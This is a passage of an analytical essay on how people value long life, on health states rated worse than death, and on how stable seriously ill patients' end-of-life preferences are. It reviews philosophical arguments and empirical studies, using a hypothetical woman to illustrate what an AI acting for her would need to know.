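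Fischer develops the reply in an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine. He borrows Kierkegaard's image of a farmer who rotates crops to argue that an immortal could study physics for a while, then walk by a stream, have dinner with a friend or practise the piano, and return to physics refreshed. New friendships could replace those that ended, as they do now. Fischer also accuses the other side of a double standard. Doctors get bored filling in insurance forms and teachers get bored marking exams, but nobody concludes that their lives are meaningless.

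Fischer then grants, for the sake of argument, Williams's main point that every project would run out and life would lose its meaning. He would still choose to live, because a life without projects can contain pleasures, as an animal's life does. He compares it to a long flight with nothing to read except the airline magazine. Passengers are bored, but they do the crossword and look forward to the meals, and they would not prefer the plane to explode. He accepts that boredom can be so severe that nothing is enjoyable, and that such a life would not be worth choosing.

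This is a good answer to the claim that everyone would rationally refuse the elixir. It is much weaker as a prediction that people would keep wanting to live, because a flight lasts hours and the passengers know it will end. Greene describes someone who enjoys a dawn walk, a few hours in the garden and a glass of wine at sunset, and sees no reason why that routine must ever bore them. Others would find it unbearable within a month. Fischer himself says that people vary greatly in how easily they get bored and in whether they would accept a meaningless life. The disagreement with Williams may therefore have no answer that holds for everyone, and an AI would need to know which kind of person it was dealing with.

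### How memory and intelligence change the verdict

Williams imagined immortals as "learning nothing and forgetting nothing". Greene's reply changes what they forget, and Yudkowsky's changes what they learn.

According to Greene, boredom depends on how repetitive experiences seem, which depends on memory. A diner who has forgotten a restaurant can enjoy the same dish as if it were new. Greene suggests leaving human memory much as it is, fairly accurate about recent years and fading slowly, rather than wiping it at intervals. If Ruth took one trip a year and completely forgot each trip after a century, she could travel forever among little more than a hundred destinations without recognising any of them or having to change her character.

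But Greene accepts that someone living this way would also one day forget the people she now cares about. If Ruth wants more time to see her granddaughter grow up, years in which she no longer remembers having a granddaughter don't fulfill that wish. Greene can reply that ordinary lives already include losses of this kind, since adults remember little of early childhood, and that an unbroken chain of memories would still link each period of Ruth's life to the one before. That reply makes it plausible that she would survive, but it gives her 45-year-old self little reason to want those later centuries.

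Samuel Scheffler made a different objection in 2013, arguing that people value things as they do because their time is scarce, and that immortals would have no real idea of loss, danger or risk. Greene answers that immortals' foresight could be limited, so they need not know that they will never die. They might also care more about the near future than the distant future, as people do now. Someone who gave no weight to anything more than a thousand years ahead would decide much like someone who expected to live another thousand years. Greene also cites Niko Kolodny's observation that small children care intensely about their parents' attention without much grasp of their own mortality.

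Greene also argues more generally that boredom is avoidable. Depression often takes away the desires that make people want to live, and doctors can treat it by altering the brain without turning the patient into someone else. Future treatments might relieve an immortal's boredom in the same way. But depression can make a good life look worthless, whereas Ruth's boredom after 900 years might be an accurate judgement that she has nothing left to do. In that case, a drug could remove the feeling without giving her anything to do.

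Yudkowsky says that a person whose mind kept growing would always have something to do. His later writing treats the question of whether people would ever run out of fun as a field of study, and *Fun Theory* describes endless boredom as a standard objection to research on longer lives. His early answer, in *Singularity Fun Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2002), starts with the pleasure of solving hard problems that are new to the solver. Someone who has worked out how to solve a Rubik's Cube gets less pleasure from the next one. A more intelligent mind would tire of human puzzles even faster, because it would see that many of them are the same puzzle. But it could also understand problems that are beyond people today, and Yudkowsky argues that each gain in intelligence opens up more problems than it makes boring.

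His main evidence is the difference between apes and humans, and he says he lacks the mathematics to prove the general claim. The number of possible problem descriptions grows quickly, doubling with each extra binary digit, so 30 digits allow about a billion and 40 about a trillion. But many of those would describe dull problems or the same problem twice, so counting them doesn't show how much there is to enjoy.

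Yudkowsky also doubts that abstract problems alone would satisfy anyone for a million years. He proposes redesigning emotions so that people care about the new problems as they now care about food or sex. His later essay *In Praise of Boredom* limits the search for novelty to activities between the simplest and the most fundamental, so that nobody needs to tire of breathing or of caring about other minds. All this might keep a mind interested, but it also brings back the other half of Williams's dilemma. A mind with redesigned emotions and interests that Ruth could not understand might have excellent reasons to live that had little to do with hers.

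Suppose everyone begins with a daily chance of 1 in 100,000 of permanently losing the wish to live, and that chance doubles, stays the same or halves at the end of each century. The table shows the share of people who would still want to live under each assumption.

| Daily chance of losing the wish | After 100 years | After 300 years | After 1,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every century | 69% | 8% | Almost 0% | 0% |
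| Stays the same | 69% | 33% | 3% | 0% |
| Halves every century | 69% | 53% | 48% | 48% |

If boredom builds up as Williams expected, the daily chance of losing the wish for another day should rise. Fading memory might hold the chance steady, but everyone would still lose the wish eventually. Growing abilities might make the chance fall. Some people can keep the wish forever only if the daily chances add up to a finite total over endless time. If the chance halves every century, the total is about 0.73, and exp(−0.73), or 48%, of people never lose the wish.

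After the first hundred years, the three rows are identical. Nobody has lived much longer than that, so we could not tell these three futures apart even with perfect records of everyone's wish to live.

### Answers beyond the cognitive horizon

A person's cognitive horizon is how far ahead, and in how much detail, she can picture her own future when forming a preference. At 45, Ruth can probably picture being 70. She may know which house she would live in and which friends she would hope to see. If asked whether she would like to live for 1,000 years, she may picture the same house and friends, or a pleasant week repeated about fifty thousand times. Fischer also describes only a few days of an immortal life, then asks why it could not continue indefinitely.

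Greene is sceptical of appeals to imagination on either side, arguing that if nobody can imagine a very long life, nobody should expect imagination to predict accurately how it would feel. Nagel could not imagine becoming bored with life and wondered whether Williams was more easily bored than he was. Moore later suggested that a philosopher's choice between the two views reflects temperament more than evidence.

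The problem is worse with larger numbers. *The Lifespan Dilemma*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, begins with an 80% chance of living for 10^(10 billion) years and a 20% chance of dying within an hour. It then adds a series of offers, each slightly lowering the chance of survival for an immensely longer life. Each offer can look attractive to someone who thinks that more life is always better. But if each one multiplied the chance of survival by 0.999999, accepting ten million of them would reduce the chance of surviving the hour from 80% to about 1 in 27,500. Ruth cannot picture any difference between the lifespans on offer, so her choices would depend entirely on whether she trusted the arithmetic.

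Her answer about 1,000 years is still evidence of how she feels now. If she says yes, she probably enjoys her life, has projects she doesn't expect to finish, and has no objection in principle to a very long life. If she says no, she may be tired, or afraid of outliving everyone she loves. Neither answer is much evidence of how she would feel in her ninth century, and refusing 1,000 years is very weak evidence that she would refuse ten more years.

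Some answers depend less on imagination. A person who agrees with Moore that mortality makes meaning possible has a reason to refuse an endless life, whatever that life would be like, and someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that healthy life is good at any length has a reason to accept one. Such answers can stay the same for decades because the principles behind them do. But they are only as reliable as those principles, and few people have tested theirs against a life that nobody has lived. An AI could find out which kind of answer Ruth had given by asking her to describe the life she had in mind and then changing the details. If her answer changed when she imagined her friends living on with her, it had depended on her expecting to be lonely.

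It also matters whether she could change her mind. Fischer describes choosing another week every week as equivalent to choosing to live for ever. The result would be the same if he never refused, but the weekly choice lets him stop, and an irrevocable commitment does not. The 42% of Donner's first sample who chose an unlimited life may have had either kind of choice in mind. Someone who can picture thirty years ahead has good reason to want those years and a further choice at the end of them. She has much weaker reason to give up that choice, or to refuse a treatment now because she cannot imagine enjoying the year 3000. Fischer ends his essay by asking for at least a few million years, after which he will see how it goes. An AI could help him go on living without his ever deciding whether he wanted to live for ever.

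## Health conditions that healthy people rate as worse than death

Ruth can reach her cognitive horizon by imagining severe disability, as well as by imagining the year 3000. At 45 and in good health, she may be unable to picture an ordinary day when she could not walk or wash herself. Health economists ask people like her to judge such lives anyway, and health services use the answers when deciding which treatments to pay for. The usual method is the time trade-off, which values a health condition by how many years of life a person would give up to avoid it.

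### How the time trade-off works

An interviewer describes a condition to Ruth and asks whether she would rather live with it for ten years and then die, or die now. If she chooses to live, he asks her to compare those ten years with a shorter life in full health, and changes the length of the healthy life until she finds the two equally good. If that happens at six years, the condition has a value of 6/10, or 0.6, on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0.

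If she chooses to die, he has to ask a different question, because she can't give up more than all ten years. He offers her a choice between immediate death and some years in the condition followed by enough healthy years to bring the total to ten. Suppose she finds six years in the condition followed by four healthy years exactly as good as dying now. Dying now is worth 0 and the four healthy years are worth 4, so the six years in the condition must be worth −4, or about −0.67 per year.

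If x is the number of healthy years, the value is x/10 for a condition better than death and −x/(10 − x) for one worse than death. *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States* recorded answers in steps of three months, so the lowest possible value was −39, for someone who needed nine years and nine months of full health to make up for three months in the condition. A few such answers could outweigh everyone else's. If nine people valued a condition at 0.5 and a tenth valued it at −39, the average would be −3.45, and the group would appear to think the condition far worse than death.

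To prevent this, researchers usually replace each negative value v with v/(1 − v), which turns −39 into −0.975 and Ruth's −0.67 into −0.4. For Ruth, this is the same as dividing her four healthy years by all ten years instead of by the six in the condition. The average for the group of ten rises to 0.35. Rescaling keeps the negative answers in the same order, but the new values no longer match the trade people made. At −0.4 a year, six years in the condition would be worth −2.4, and the four healthy years would bring the total to +1.6. Ruth should then prefer the ten years to death, although she said the two were equal.

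According to *Lead versus lag-time trade-off variants*, some researchers also doubt that the two questions measure on the same scale. Only the healthy years vary in the first question, while the years in the condition also vary in the second. One alternative adds healthy years to both options so that people always have more time to give up. According to *Introducing the composite time trade-off*, this caused serious framing effects and inconsistent answers. Many interviewers now ask the ordinary question first and add healthy years only for conditions the person considers worse than death.

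### How a third of conditions fell below death

Much of this research uses EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The original version offers three answers in each area (no problems, some problems or extreme problems), so it distinguishes 3⁵ = 243 conditions. *People in states worse than dead* (Bernfort, Gerdle and colleagues, 2018) describes how British researchers valued these conditions. About 3,000 members of the public each judged 13 imaginary conditions, covering 45 in total, and a statistical model estimated values for the rest. The resulting list, known as a value set, rates about a third of the 243 conditions as worse than death.

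The model contributed to that result. In *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, Biz, Alava and Wailoo (2026) point out that the model subtracts an extra 0.269 from any condition with an extreme problem in at least one area, which includes 211 of the 243 conditions. Someone confined to bed and in extreme pain, but with no other problems, gets a value of about −0.05. Without the extra deduction the value would be 0.22, though refitting the model without it would have changed the other numbers too. The researchers who built the model chose the deduction because it fitted people's answers, but it applies equally to conditions that nobody judged.

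Later studies used a version of the questionnaire with five answers in each area, and got different results.

| Value set | People interviewed | Lowest value | Adults in England with a value below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 1997 | 2,997 | −0.594 | 1.5% |
| England, 2018 | 996 | −0.285 | 0.7% |
| UK, 2026 | 1,200 | −0.567 | 1.2% |

The last column comes from Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*. They applied the oldest value set to a 2014 health survey and the other two to a 2017 survey, so the 0.7% and the 1.2% come from the same people. In the 2018 study, *Valuing health-related quality of life*, only 5.1% of conditions were rated worse than death. Reviewers later questioned how some of its interviewers had worked, and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on value for money, did not adopt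 it. NICE has used the newest set since 27 August 2026. It argues in its *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) that answers collected in the early 1990s are unlikely to reflect what people care about now.

These numbers affect which treatments patients get. Economists multiply the value of a condition by the years a patient spends in it to get quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs. A drug that gives someone two more years in a condition valued at −0.2 counts as a harm equal to losing 0.4 years of healthy life. In *Towards a Pluralistic Conception of Value in Health*, Schneider calls the QALY ableist because of what such negative values imply.

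Higher values for severe illness don't help every patient, however. If the value of a condition rises from 0.2 to 0.4, an extra year in it counts for twice as much, but a cure gains only 0.6 a year instead of 0.8. When Biz and colleagues recalculated 39 past decisions with the new values, the cost of each QALY fell by 11% on average for cancer drugs but rose by 61% for drugs that relieved other illnesses without prolonging life. NICE accepts that some people with chronic and disabling conditions could lose out.

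### Happy people in conditions rated below death

Bernfort and colleagues looked for people living in conditions that the British public had rated as worse than death. They posted questionnaires to 10,000 people aged 65 or over in two neighbouring Swedish municipalities, and 6,611 gave usable answers. Of these, 115 were in such conditions. About 45% of the 115 described themselves as happy or fairly happy, 46% called their lives at least quite satisfactory, and fewer than 15% were very dissatisfied.

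A system relying on the British values would have counted about fifty happy or fairly happy respondents as better off dead. The researchers did not ask anyone to trade years or to compare their life with death, so the survey doesn't prove that every happy respondent would choose to go on living. It also doesn't show what the other 55% would choose, since a person can be unhappy and still very much want to live.

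Some of the gap may come from comparing different populations. The British respondents were adults of all ages, while the 115 Swedes were 81 on average, and people that age may mind trouble with walking less than a 30-year-old would. The British respondents also had to imagine ten years in each condition, which is longer than many of the Swedes could expect to live. The true share of happy people in these conditions could also be lower than 45%, because the oldest and poorest people were less likely to return the questionnaire and some of those in the worst health may have been unable to fill it in.

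### Locked-in syndrome

People with severe, lasting disabilities often report good lives, which researchers call the disability paradox. Locked-in syndrome is an extreme example. It usually follows a stroke in the brainstem and leaves a person fully conscious but unable to speak or move their arms and legs, so they communicate by blinking or moving their eyes. *A European survey on attitudes towards pain and end of life issues* covered 3,332 people at conferences, about half of them doctors or other clinicians. Of those surveyed, 56% said they would not want to be kept alive in this condition, yet 75% opposed withdrawing treatment from patients who had it.

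Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011), in *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, asked patients with locked-in syndrome to rate their own lives from −5, the worst period they could remember, to +5, the best period before they became locked in. Of the 65 patients analyzed, 72% gave a rating of 0 or above, which the researchers counted as happy. Zero is only halfway between a patient's worst and best times, but the median rating in the happy group was +3. In the unhappy group it was −4.

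The researchers invited 168 patients, all members of a French patients' association, and 91 replied. They excluded 26 replies with missing answers, mostly about well-being, and those patients had less education and more pain than the 65 who remained. If all 103 patients missing from the analysis were unhappy, the happy share would be 28% instead of 72%. That assumption is extreme, but Bruno and colleagues think most of the likely biases made the results look too positive. Patients also needed a carer's help to answer, which may have discouraged complaints.

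Only four of the 59 patients who answered the question about euthanasia wanted it, although it was illegal in France and some may have been reluctant to admit wanting it. But 58% did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped, and even among the happy patients only half wanted resuscitation. The 58% is close to the 56% of conference attendees who would not want to be kept alive. Healthy people may be roughly right about how many locked-in patients would refuse to have their lives prolonged, even if they badly misjudge how those patients feel.

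The resuscitation figure is uncertain. *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, another study of French patients, surveyed 67 people in 2007, and 67% of them said they would consider resuscitation. The wording of the questions may explain much of the difference.

Patients who had been locked in for longer were happier. They may have adapted, or unhappy patients may have died sooner. Following the same patients over time partly separates these explanations. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* reports that nearly 75% of 39 patients had a stable or improved quality of life after six years, but the study could only include patients who survived and answered again.

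Bruno and colleagues recommend a waiting period when someone recently paralysed asks to die, because well-being may take up to a year to settle. Waiting makes sense even if some long-term patients are unhappy, since a person in the first weeks cannot know whether she will be one of them.

### What healthy people expect from dialysis

Dialysis patients depend on a machine to filter their blood, usually three times a week for about three hours each time. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005), Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues gave handheld computers to 49 patients and 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. For a week, participants used them to rate their current mood at random moments, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant), so that they didn't have to rely on memory.

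| | Dialysis patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Average mood during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Mood they expected on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Mood patients expected if they had never been ill | 1.16 | (not asked) |

The difference in actual mood between the patients and the healthy people was small enough to be due to chance. The healthy people had read a description of life on dialysis, and most had imagined living with it for at least a year, but they still expected it to be unpleasant on average. The description seems to have been fair, because patients who read it gave a figure close to their own actual mood. The healthy people also underestimated their own mood by about 0.2 points, which is much too little to explain an error of more than a full point.

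Only 35% of eligible patients agreed to take part, so the participants may have been unusually cheerful. To check, Riis and colleagues asked many of those who declined to rate their mood in a typical week. Their average was 0.74, almost the same as the participants'. This makes a large selection effect less likely than in the locked-in survey, though the study included only people who had survived at least three months of dialysis.

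Mood is also only part of what people care about. Healthy people may dread dialysis because it would limit their work or travel, and a pleasant average mood among patients doesn't show that those losses are unimportant. The patients also thought that illness had made them much less happy. They believed that without it they would have been happier than the healthy people actually were.

### Lower standards or better information

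Healthy people may be mistaken about illness, because they picture the first terrible weeks or forget how much of life would stay the same. Alternatively, ill people may have lowered their standards. They might only be using the scale differently, calling a day "very pleasant" that they would once have called ordinary, or they might really have stopped wanting the things they have lost.

If Ruth stopped wanting what she had lost, her new preference would be adaptive. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster took the idea from Aesop's fox, who can't reach the grapes and so decides that they are sour and he doesn't want them. In Elster's account, the fox's preference changes without his noticing, to relieve the frustration of wanting something out of reach. Elster contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want less, and with learning. The fox may well want the grapes again if he becomes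 able to reach them, whereas someone who has learned from living in both a city and a village that they prefer the village will probably still prefer it when a flat in the city becomes available.

The economist Amartya Sen used the idea to criticise measuring people's welfare by their satisfaction. People who have been poor or oppressed all their lives may learn to take pleasure in small mercies and stop hoping for what they are unlikely to get. Their contentment then makes their deprivation look less serious than it is. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), proposed judging such preferences against a list of things every person should be able to do and be. A woman's acceptance of hunger or violence doesn't make it just if she accepts it because she has never known anything else.

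Disability scholars object when people apply this argument to disabled people. In *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that it is often circular. People who dismiss a disabled person's good opinion of her life as adaptive have to assume that disability makes life worse, but her opinion is evidence about whether it does. The same reasoning would let a majority dismiss the contentment of any minority whose lives it would not want. On this view, adjusting to a disability can be a way of learning. After a year in a wheelchair, Ruth knows which of her activities depended on walking, while a healthy person has to guess.

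Both accounts could be true of the same person. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* argues that social scientists have treated adaptation too much like the senses getting used to a smell or a bright light, when it covers several processes. Ruth may have learned that she can still garden from a chair, stopped wanting to climb mountains because the wish hurt, and lowered her standard for a good day. A single rating of her life combines all three changes.

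Three kinds of evidence would help to separate them.

| Evidence | If healthy people are mistaken | If ill people use the scale differently | If ill people have stopped wanting what they lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years that ill people would give up to be healthy | Few | Many | Few |
| How people rate their illness after recovering | As highly as they did at the time | Lower | Lower |
| What healthy people expect after learning how patients live | Closer to patients' own ratings | Little change | Little change |

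The available evidence is mixed. Riis and colleagues doubt that a different use of the scale explains their results, because their related studies found a larger gap between patients and healthy people when the scale's points were clearly defined. The dialysis patients also don't fit Elster's fable very well, because if anything they overestimated good health instead of devaluing it.

A study of bowel surgery further supports the idea that people adjust because they have no alternative. Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Happily Hopeless*, followed patients after operations that diverted the bowel to an opening in the abdomen, so that waste collected in a bag. The change was permanent for some patients, but surgeons might later reverse it for others. Patients rated their lives from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best). Over six months, the average rating rose from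 5.57 to 6.89 among those with a permanent opening and fell from 5.80 to 5.29 among those who could still hope for a reversal. The two groups had similar symptoms, so if patients adapted only by learning to live with the bag, both groups' ratings should have risen.

This result is fragile. Only 33 patients gave comparable answers at the beginning and end, 14 of them with a temporary opening. By six months, surgeons had reversed 13 of the temporary openings, and those patients were excluded from the comparison. The ones who remained may have been unhappy because their reversal was late or in doubt. Still, if hope does make it harder to adapt, being more content doesn't prove that a patient is better off, since hardly anyone would choose the permanent opening in order to be happier with it.

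People who have recovered are not perfect judges either. Smith and several of the same colleagues reported in 2006 that former patients rated life with a colostomy lower than current patients did. Recovery may have freed them to admit how bad it was, or they may have forgotten how well they had coped. Asking the same people the same questions before an illness, during it and after recovery would show which of their opinions changed and when.

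Even if Ruth has lowered her standards, death would not necessarily be better for her. Lower standards may explain why she no longer minds missing the mountains, and they may be a reason to offer her treatment she hasn't asked for. But when the alternative to life in a wheelchair is death rather than better health, her enjoyment of the garden is a reason to go on living, however she came to be satisfied with it. Her choices about treatment may also change during an illness, and a rating made in good health cannot reflect that change.

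### Accepting a normal lifespan

Yudkowsky makes a charge like Elster's against people who accept that they will die at 80 or 90. *How to Seem (and Be) Deep* (2007) describes a discussion group where people spoke of the benefits of death. Yudkowsky told them that if people got hit on the head with a baseball bat every week, they would soon invent reasons why it was good for them, but someone who wasn't being hit would not ask to start. He thinks an immortal would likewise refuse to die for death's supposed benefits. If he is right, people who praise death are making peace with something they cannot avoid.

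The thought experiment is a useful check on excuses, but an immortal would not be a neutral judge. She would have built her work, friendships and plans on the expectation that she would never die, which could distort her preferences just as a limited lifespan may distort ours. Like the healthy people in the dialysis study, who badly misjudged how life on dialysis would feel, she would be judging a life she had never lived. She might still be right to want to keep her immortality, as they were right to want to keep their kidneys.

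One commenter on the essay said that a missed chance to kiss the woman he loved mattered because it would never come again. Another compared this attitude to Stockholm syndrome, in which hostages grow attached to their captors. Someone else had compared countries and found no link between longer lives and boredom. This is some evidence against the claim that each extra decade makes life less meaningful, but we can infer little from it about lives several times longer than any on record.

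Most people have not fully adapted the lifespan they want to their own prospects. In Pew's survey, Black Americans wanted to live to older ages than Asian Americans did, despite their lower life expectancy, and more than half of the people Lang and Rupprecht questioned wanted to live longer than they expected to. But people's answers tend to stay close to the longest lives they see around them, and they may have adapted to that limit instead.

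The first item on Nussbaum's list is being able to live to the end of a human life of normal length. By that standard, a woman who accepts dying at 40 because everyone in her village does has an adaptive preference, while one who accepts dying at 90 does not. A supporter of life extension could reply that this standard is itself an adaptation to what medicine can now do. Nussbaum's answer is that some adjustment to our limits is healthy. Children who want to fly like birds, for example, give up the wish and are probably better off for it. But this example supports her only as long as children have no way to fly.

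The charge of adaptation can also be made against people who want to live for ever. Elster described the opposite of sour grapes, in which people want something because they cannot have it. Fear may also contribute, since people in the German samples with a greater fear of death wanted to live longer. A wish for endless life might then be mainly a wish to stop being afraid, which losing the fear could satisfy. And if hope prevents people from adapting, as Smith and colleagues suggest, someone who expects medicine to defeat ageing may be discontented with a lifespan that others find ample.

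None of this proves that either wish is mistaken. Suppose 80% of people would accept a normal lifespan whether it was best for them or a much longer life would be better. Ruth's acceptance would then be no evidence either way. If only 40% would accept it when a longer life would be better, her acceptance would double the odds that a normal lifespan was best for her. Her acceptance would count against a normal lifespan only if people were more likely to accept one when a longer life would be better, and adaptation alone doesn't produce that. Similarly, learning that a wish for endless life comes from fear can weaken it as evidence that endless life is best, but fear alone doesn't make the wish evidence against endless life.

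As with her answer about 1,000 years, it is more useful to ask Ruth what her acceptance of 90 depends on. Better medicine could remove a fear of frailty, but not a wish to make room for her grandchildren's generation. In both cases, her answer at 45 is about the choices she had then. If a treatment that adds thirty healthy years becomes available when she is 70, an AI acting for her should tell her about it and ask again.

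## Seriously ill patients asked the same question repeatedly

The more times researchers ask a seriously ill patient what she wants, the more likely she is to give a different answer at least once. Many studies report only how many patients ever changed an answer, so their results depend partly on how many times researchers asked.

*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviews 25 studies of 5,711 patients, many of whom had advanced cancer, heart failure or kidney failure. Researchers asked the patients two to seven times about their goals (such as living longer or having less pain), treatments that could keep them alive, or where they wanted to die. In 10 of the 25 studies, at least half of the patients changed an answer. Earlier reviews had found that preferences were mostly stable, but they drew on studies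 that asked patients only twice, a short time apart. Murali and colleagues conclude that doctors should rely less on preferences recorded in advance and should prepare patients and families to make decisions as they arise.

### Why more interviews find more changes

In the 15 studies that Murali and colleagues rated as good, the share of patients whose preferences changed was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional interview (95% confidence interval 2 to 12). They call this analysis exploratory because it covers so few studies, but they take it as a sign that preferences are highly dynamic and that infrequent interviews miss many of the changes.

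The figure would rise with the number of interviews even if no patient changed her mind. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable if her answer changed at least once, so another interview can add people to the count but never remove them. Suppose every patient has a fixed view for or against ventilation, but has a 10% chance at each interview of giving the opposite answer because she is tired or misunderstands the question. That error rate is within the range Keswani and colleagues found in their kidney experiment. A patient will look stable over k interviews only if she gives her real view every time or the opposite every time, which has a probability of 0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ.

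| Interviews | Patients who appear to have changed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 18% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 4 | 34% |
| 6 | 47% |
| 7 | 52% |

The share rises by 29 percentage points between two interviews and six, or about 7 points for each extra interview. Murali and colleagues found the same increase, so the increase alone is not evidence that anyone's preferences changed.

Random error is unlikely to explain all the changes in the review, however. With a 10% error rate, it takes seven interviews for more than half of the patients to appear to change. For half to appear to change within three interviews, the error rate would have to be about 21%. Some changes also went in a particular direction, whereas careless answers would be expected to go both ways. In one study, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment. In another, patients who felt hopeless were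 more likely to move from wanting a longer life towards wanting a better one. But several other links in the review have no direction. One study connected depression with changes in patients' goals without reporting which way they changed, and depressed patients may just answer less consistently.

The counts have other flaws. When a study gave several figures for instability, Murali and colleagues used the highest, which makes preferences look less stable. A few studies counted patients who dropped out as having kept their preferences, which has the opposite effect.

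Response instability avoids the main problem. In the invented example, it is 18% between any two interviews, however many there are. In the London study by Etkind and colleagues, 82% of participants changed their top priority at least once, and the priority changed in 66% of pairs of consecutive interviews. That is still a lot of change, but participants chose from at least six goals, and several may have mattered to them almost equally.

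A third interview can also help distinguish errors from real changes. If a patient's first two answers differ only because of random error, her third is equally likely to match either of them. If she really changed her mind, the third should usually match the second. A count of patients who ever changed their answers leaves this information out.

Among the good studies in the review, the longer ones also did not find that a larger share of patients changed their answers. One study that asked patients only twice over six years found that fewer than a quarter had changed their goals. Slow changes of mind should add up over time, so these results are closer to what we would expect if much of the change came from errors, or from feelings that rise and fall within days.

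### Will to live, rated twice a day

In *Will to live in the terminally ill*, Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues (1999) looked for such short-term changes in cancer patients in palliative care. Patients rated their will to live twice a day throughout their stay by marking a 100 mm line. For each patient, the researchers calculated the median and largest differences between ratings made a given time apart.

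The median differences were under 10 mm at every interval. The largest differences, averaged across patients, were much bigger.

| Time between ratings | Average largest change |
|---|---|
| 12 hours | 33 mm |
| 24 hours | 36 mm |
| 7 days | 49 mm |
| 30 days | 68 mm |

Chochinov and colleagues therefore write both that will to live appeared stable and that it fluctuated substantially. Both can be true. Suppose Ruth, now dying of cancer, rates her will to live at 82, 80, 84, 79, 46, 78 and 81 mm over three and a half days. Consecutive ratings differ by 2, 4, 5, 33, 32 and 3 mm, so the median change is 4.5 mm and the largest is 33 mm. Her will to live hardly changes on most days, but it falls by about two fifths during one bad night.

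The largest change, like the count of people who ever changed, can only grow as researchers collect more ratings. Patients stayed for 22 days on average, which allows about 43 comparisons between ratings 12 hours apart. If a patient's changes followed a bell curve with a median size of 9 mm, the largest of 43 would be about 33 mm by chance alone. If the median size was 3 mm, the largest would be about 11 mm, and a change of 33 mm would need another explanation. The 30-day figure also leaves out everyone who stayed for less than a month, so the rise from 33 mm to 68 mm doesn't show how much more a typical patient's feelings change over a longer period.

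Some evidence suggests that the swings reflected how patients felt. Depression, anxiety, shortness of breath and a general sense of well-being were the best predictors of will to live, and their relative importance changed during a stay. However, patients rated all of these, including will to live, on the same form, so someone having a bad hour might have rated everything worse.

Which description matters depends on the decision. The typical rating is a good guide to what care a patient wants this week, because doctors can ask again next week. But acting on a request to die can't be undone, even if the request came from a passing low. A doctor or AI that asked twice a day and acted on any single answer would be more likely to act on what Ruth said on her worst night than one that asked only once. Asking often is safer only if the doctor or AI waits for the answers to agree before acting.

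Chochinov and Tataryn later sorted the same patients by the overall course of their will to live, according to Psychiatric News. *Total suffering and will to live in persons with life-limiting diseases* (Julião, Antunes and colleagues, 2025) found similar patterns among hospital patients in Portugal and Spain who rated themselves daily for thirty days.

| Will to live | Canada (164 patients) | Portugal and Spain (104 patients) |
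|---|---|---|
| Stayed high | 58% | 54% |
| Stayed moderate | 11% | 17% |
| Stayed low | 3% | 4% |
| Fell | 18% | 22% |
| Rose | 10% | 3% |

Julião and colleagues fitted a straight line to each patient's ratings and grouped patients by the line's height and slope. Most dying patients in both studies wanted to live, and roughly one in five gradually lost that wish. But a straight line averages out daily changes, so a patient whose line stays high can still have had terrible days.

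The 16 Canadian patients whose will to live rose had the worst nausea of any group when they were admitted. Chochinov suggested that relieving it might help such patients regain the will to live. The group was small and the study did not test this idea, but it would be easy to act on. The results may not hold for the sickest patients, because only 168 of the 585 people admitted were well enough and willing to take part.

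### Lasting goals and lasting principles

Patients' views on extending life may be less stable than their views on other goals. Besides asking participants for their top priority, Etkind and colleagues asked them to rate the importance of six goals from 0 to 4. They counted a rating as stable if it moved by no more than one point over six months. For "extend life", 61% of participants gave stable ratings. At least 80% did so for each of the other goals, which were quality of life, independence, comfort, supporting the people close to them and staying out of hospital.

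Part of the difference comes from the scale. Most participants rated the other five goals as important every time, so those ratings had little room to change. Participants disagreed more about extending life, and many rated it near one end of the scale or the other, so anyone who changed her mind could move a long way. Even so, an AI deciding whether to prolong someone's life would need to know how much she values a longer life, and participants were least settled on that goal.

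Seventeen participants also gave longer interviews. Some expected their preferences to stay the same but gave changing answers on the questionnaire, and others expected their preferences to change but gave stable answers. People may therefore be poor judges of how stable their preferences are, which matters for a much larger study that reached the opposite conclusion from Murali and colleagues.

van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues (2018), in *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events*, followed 5,726 Dutch people with advance directives for six years. Most belonged to a right-to-die association, and the rest to a Christian patients' organisation whose directive rejects both futile treatment and euthanasia. Every eighteen months, those who had been through a major event, such as an illness or a bereavement, said whether it had changed their views about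 the end of life. Each time, about 97% or 98% said that their views were the same or had become stronger.

The researchers never compared a person's new answer with their old one, so someone who had forgotten their earlier view could honestly report no change. In the right-to-die association, between 6% and 10% of those who had been through such an event had altered their directive or written a new one in the previous eighteen months, although fewer than 2% said their views had changed. Some may only have been updating details, but others may have changed their views more than they realised. The study also lost people who left their association, and a member who stopped believing in a right to die would have had good reason to leave.

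The stability is probably partly real. Only about 7% of Dutch people had a directive, and those who join an association to get one are likely to have thought about death and to hold firm principles. Etkind and colleagues also found that preferences changed less when they matched a person's underlying values. A belief that nobody should have to live in a nursing home against her will can more easily stay the same after a heart attack than a guess about how a ventilator would feel. That stability doesn't settle how much authority the belief should have once the person can no longer decide.

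### How long a wish to die lasts

Studies of changing preferences rarely ask about a wish to die. *Exploring older people’s end-of-life care preferences over time* covers 39 studies, and only five of their 48 preference measures concerned assisted death or a wish to die. The largest set of repeated answers comes from TILDA, a general study of ageing in Ireland whose participants lived at home and were mostly not close to death.

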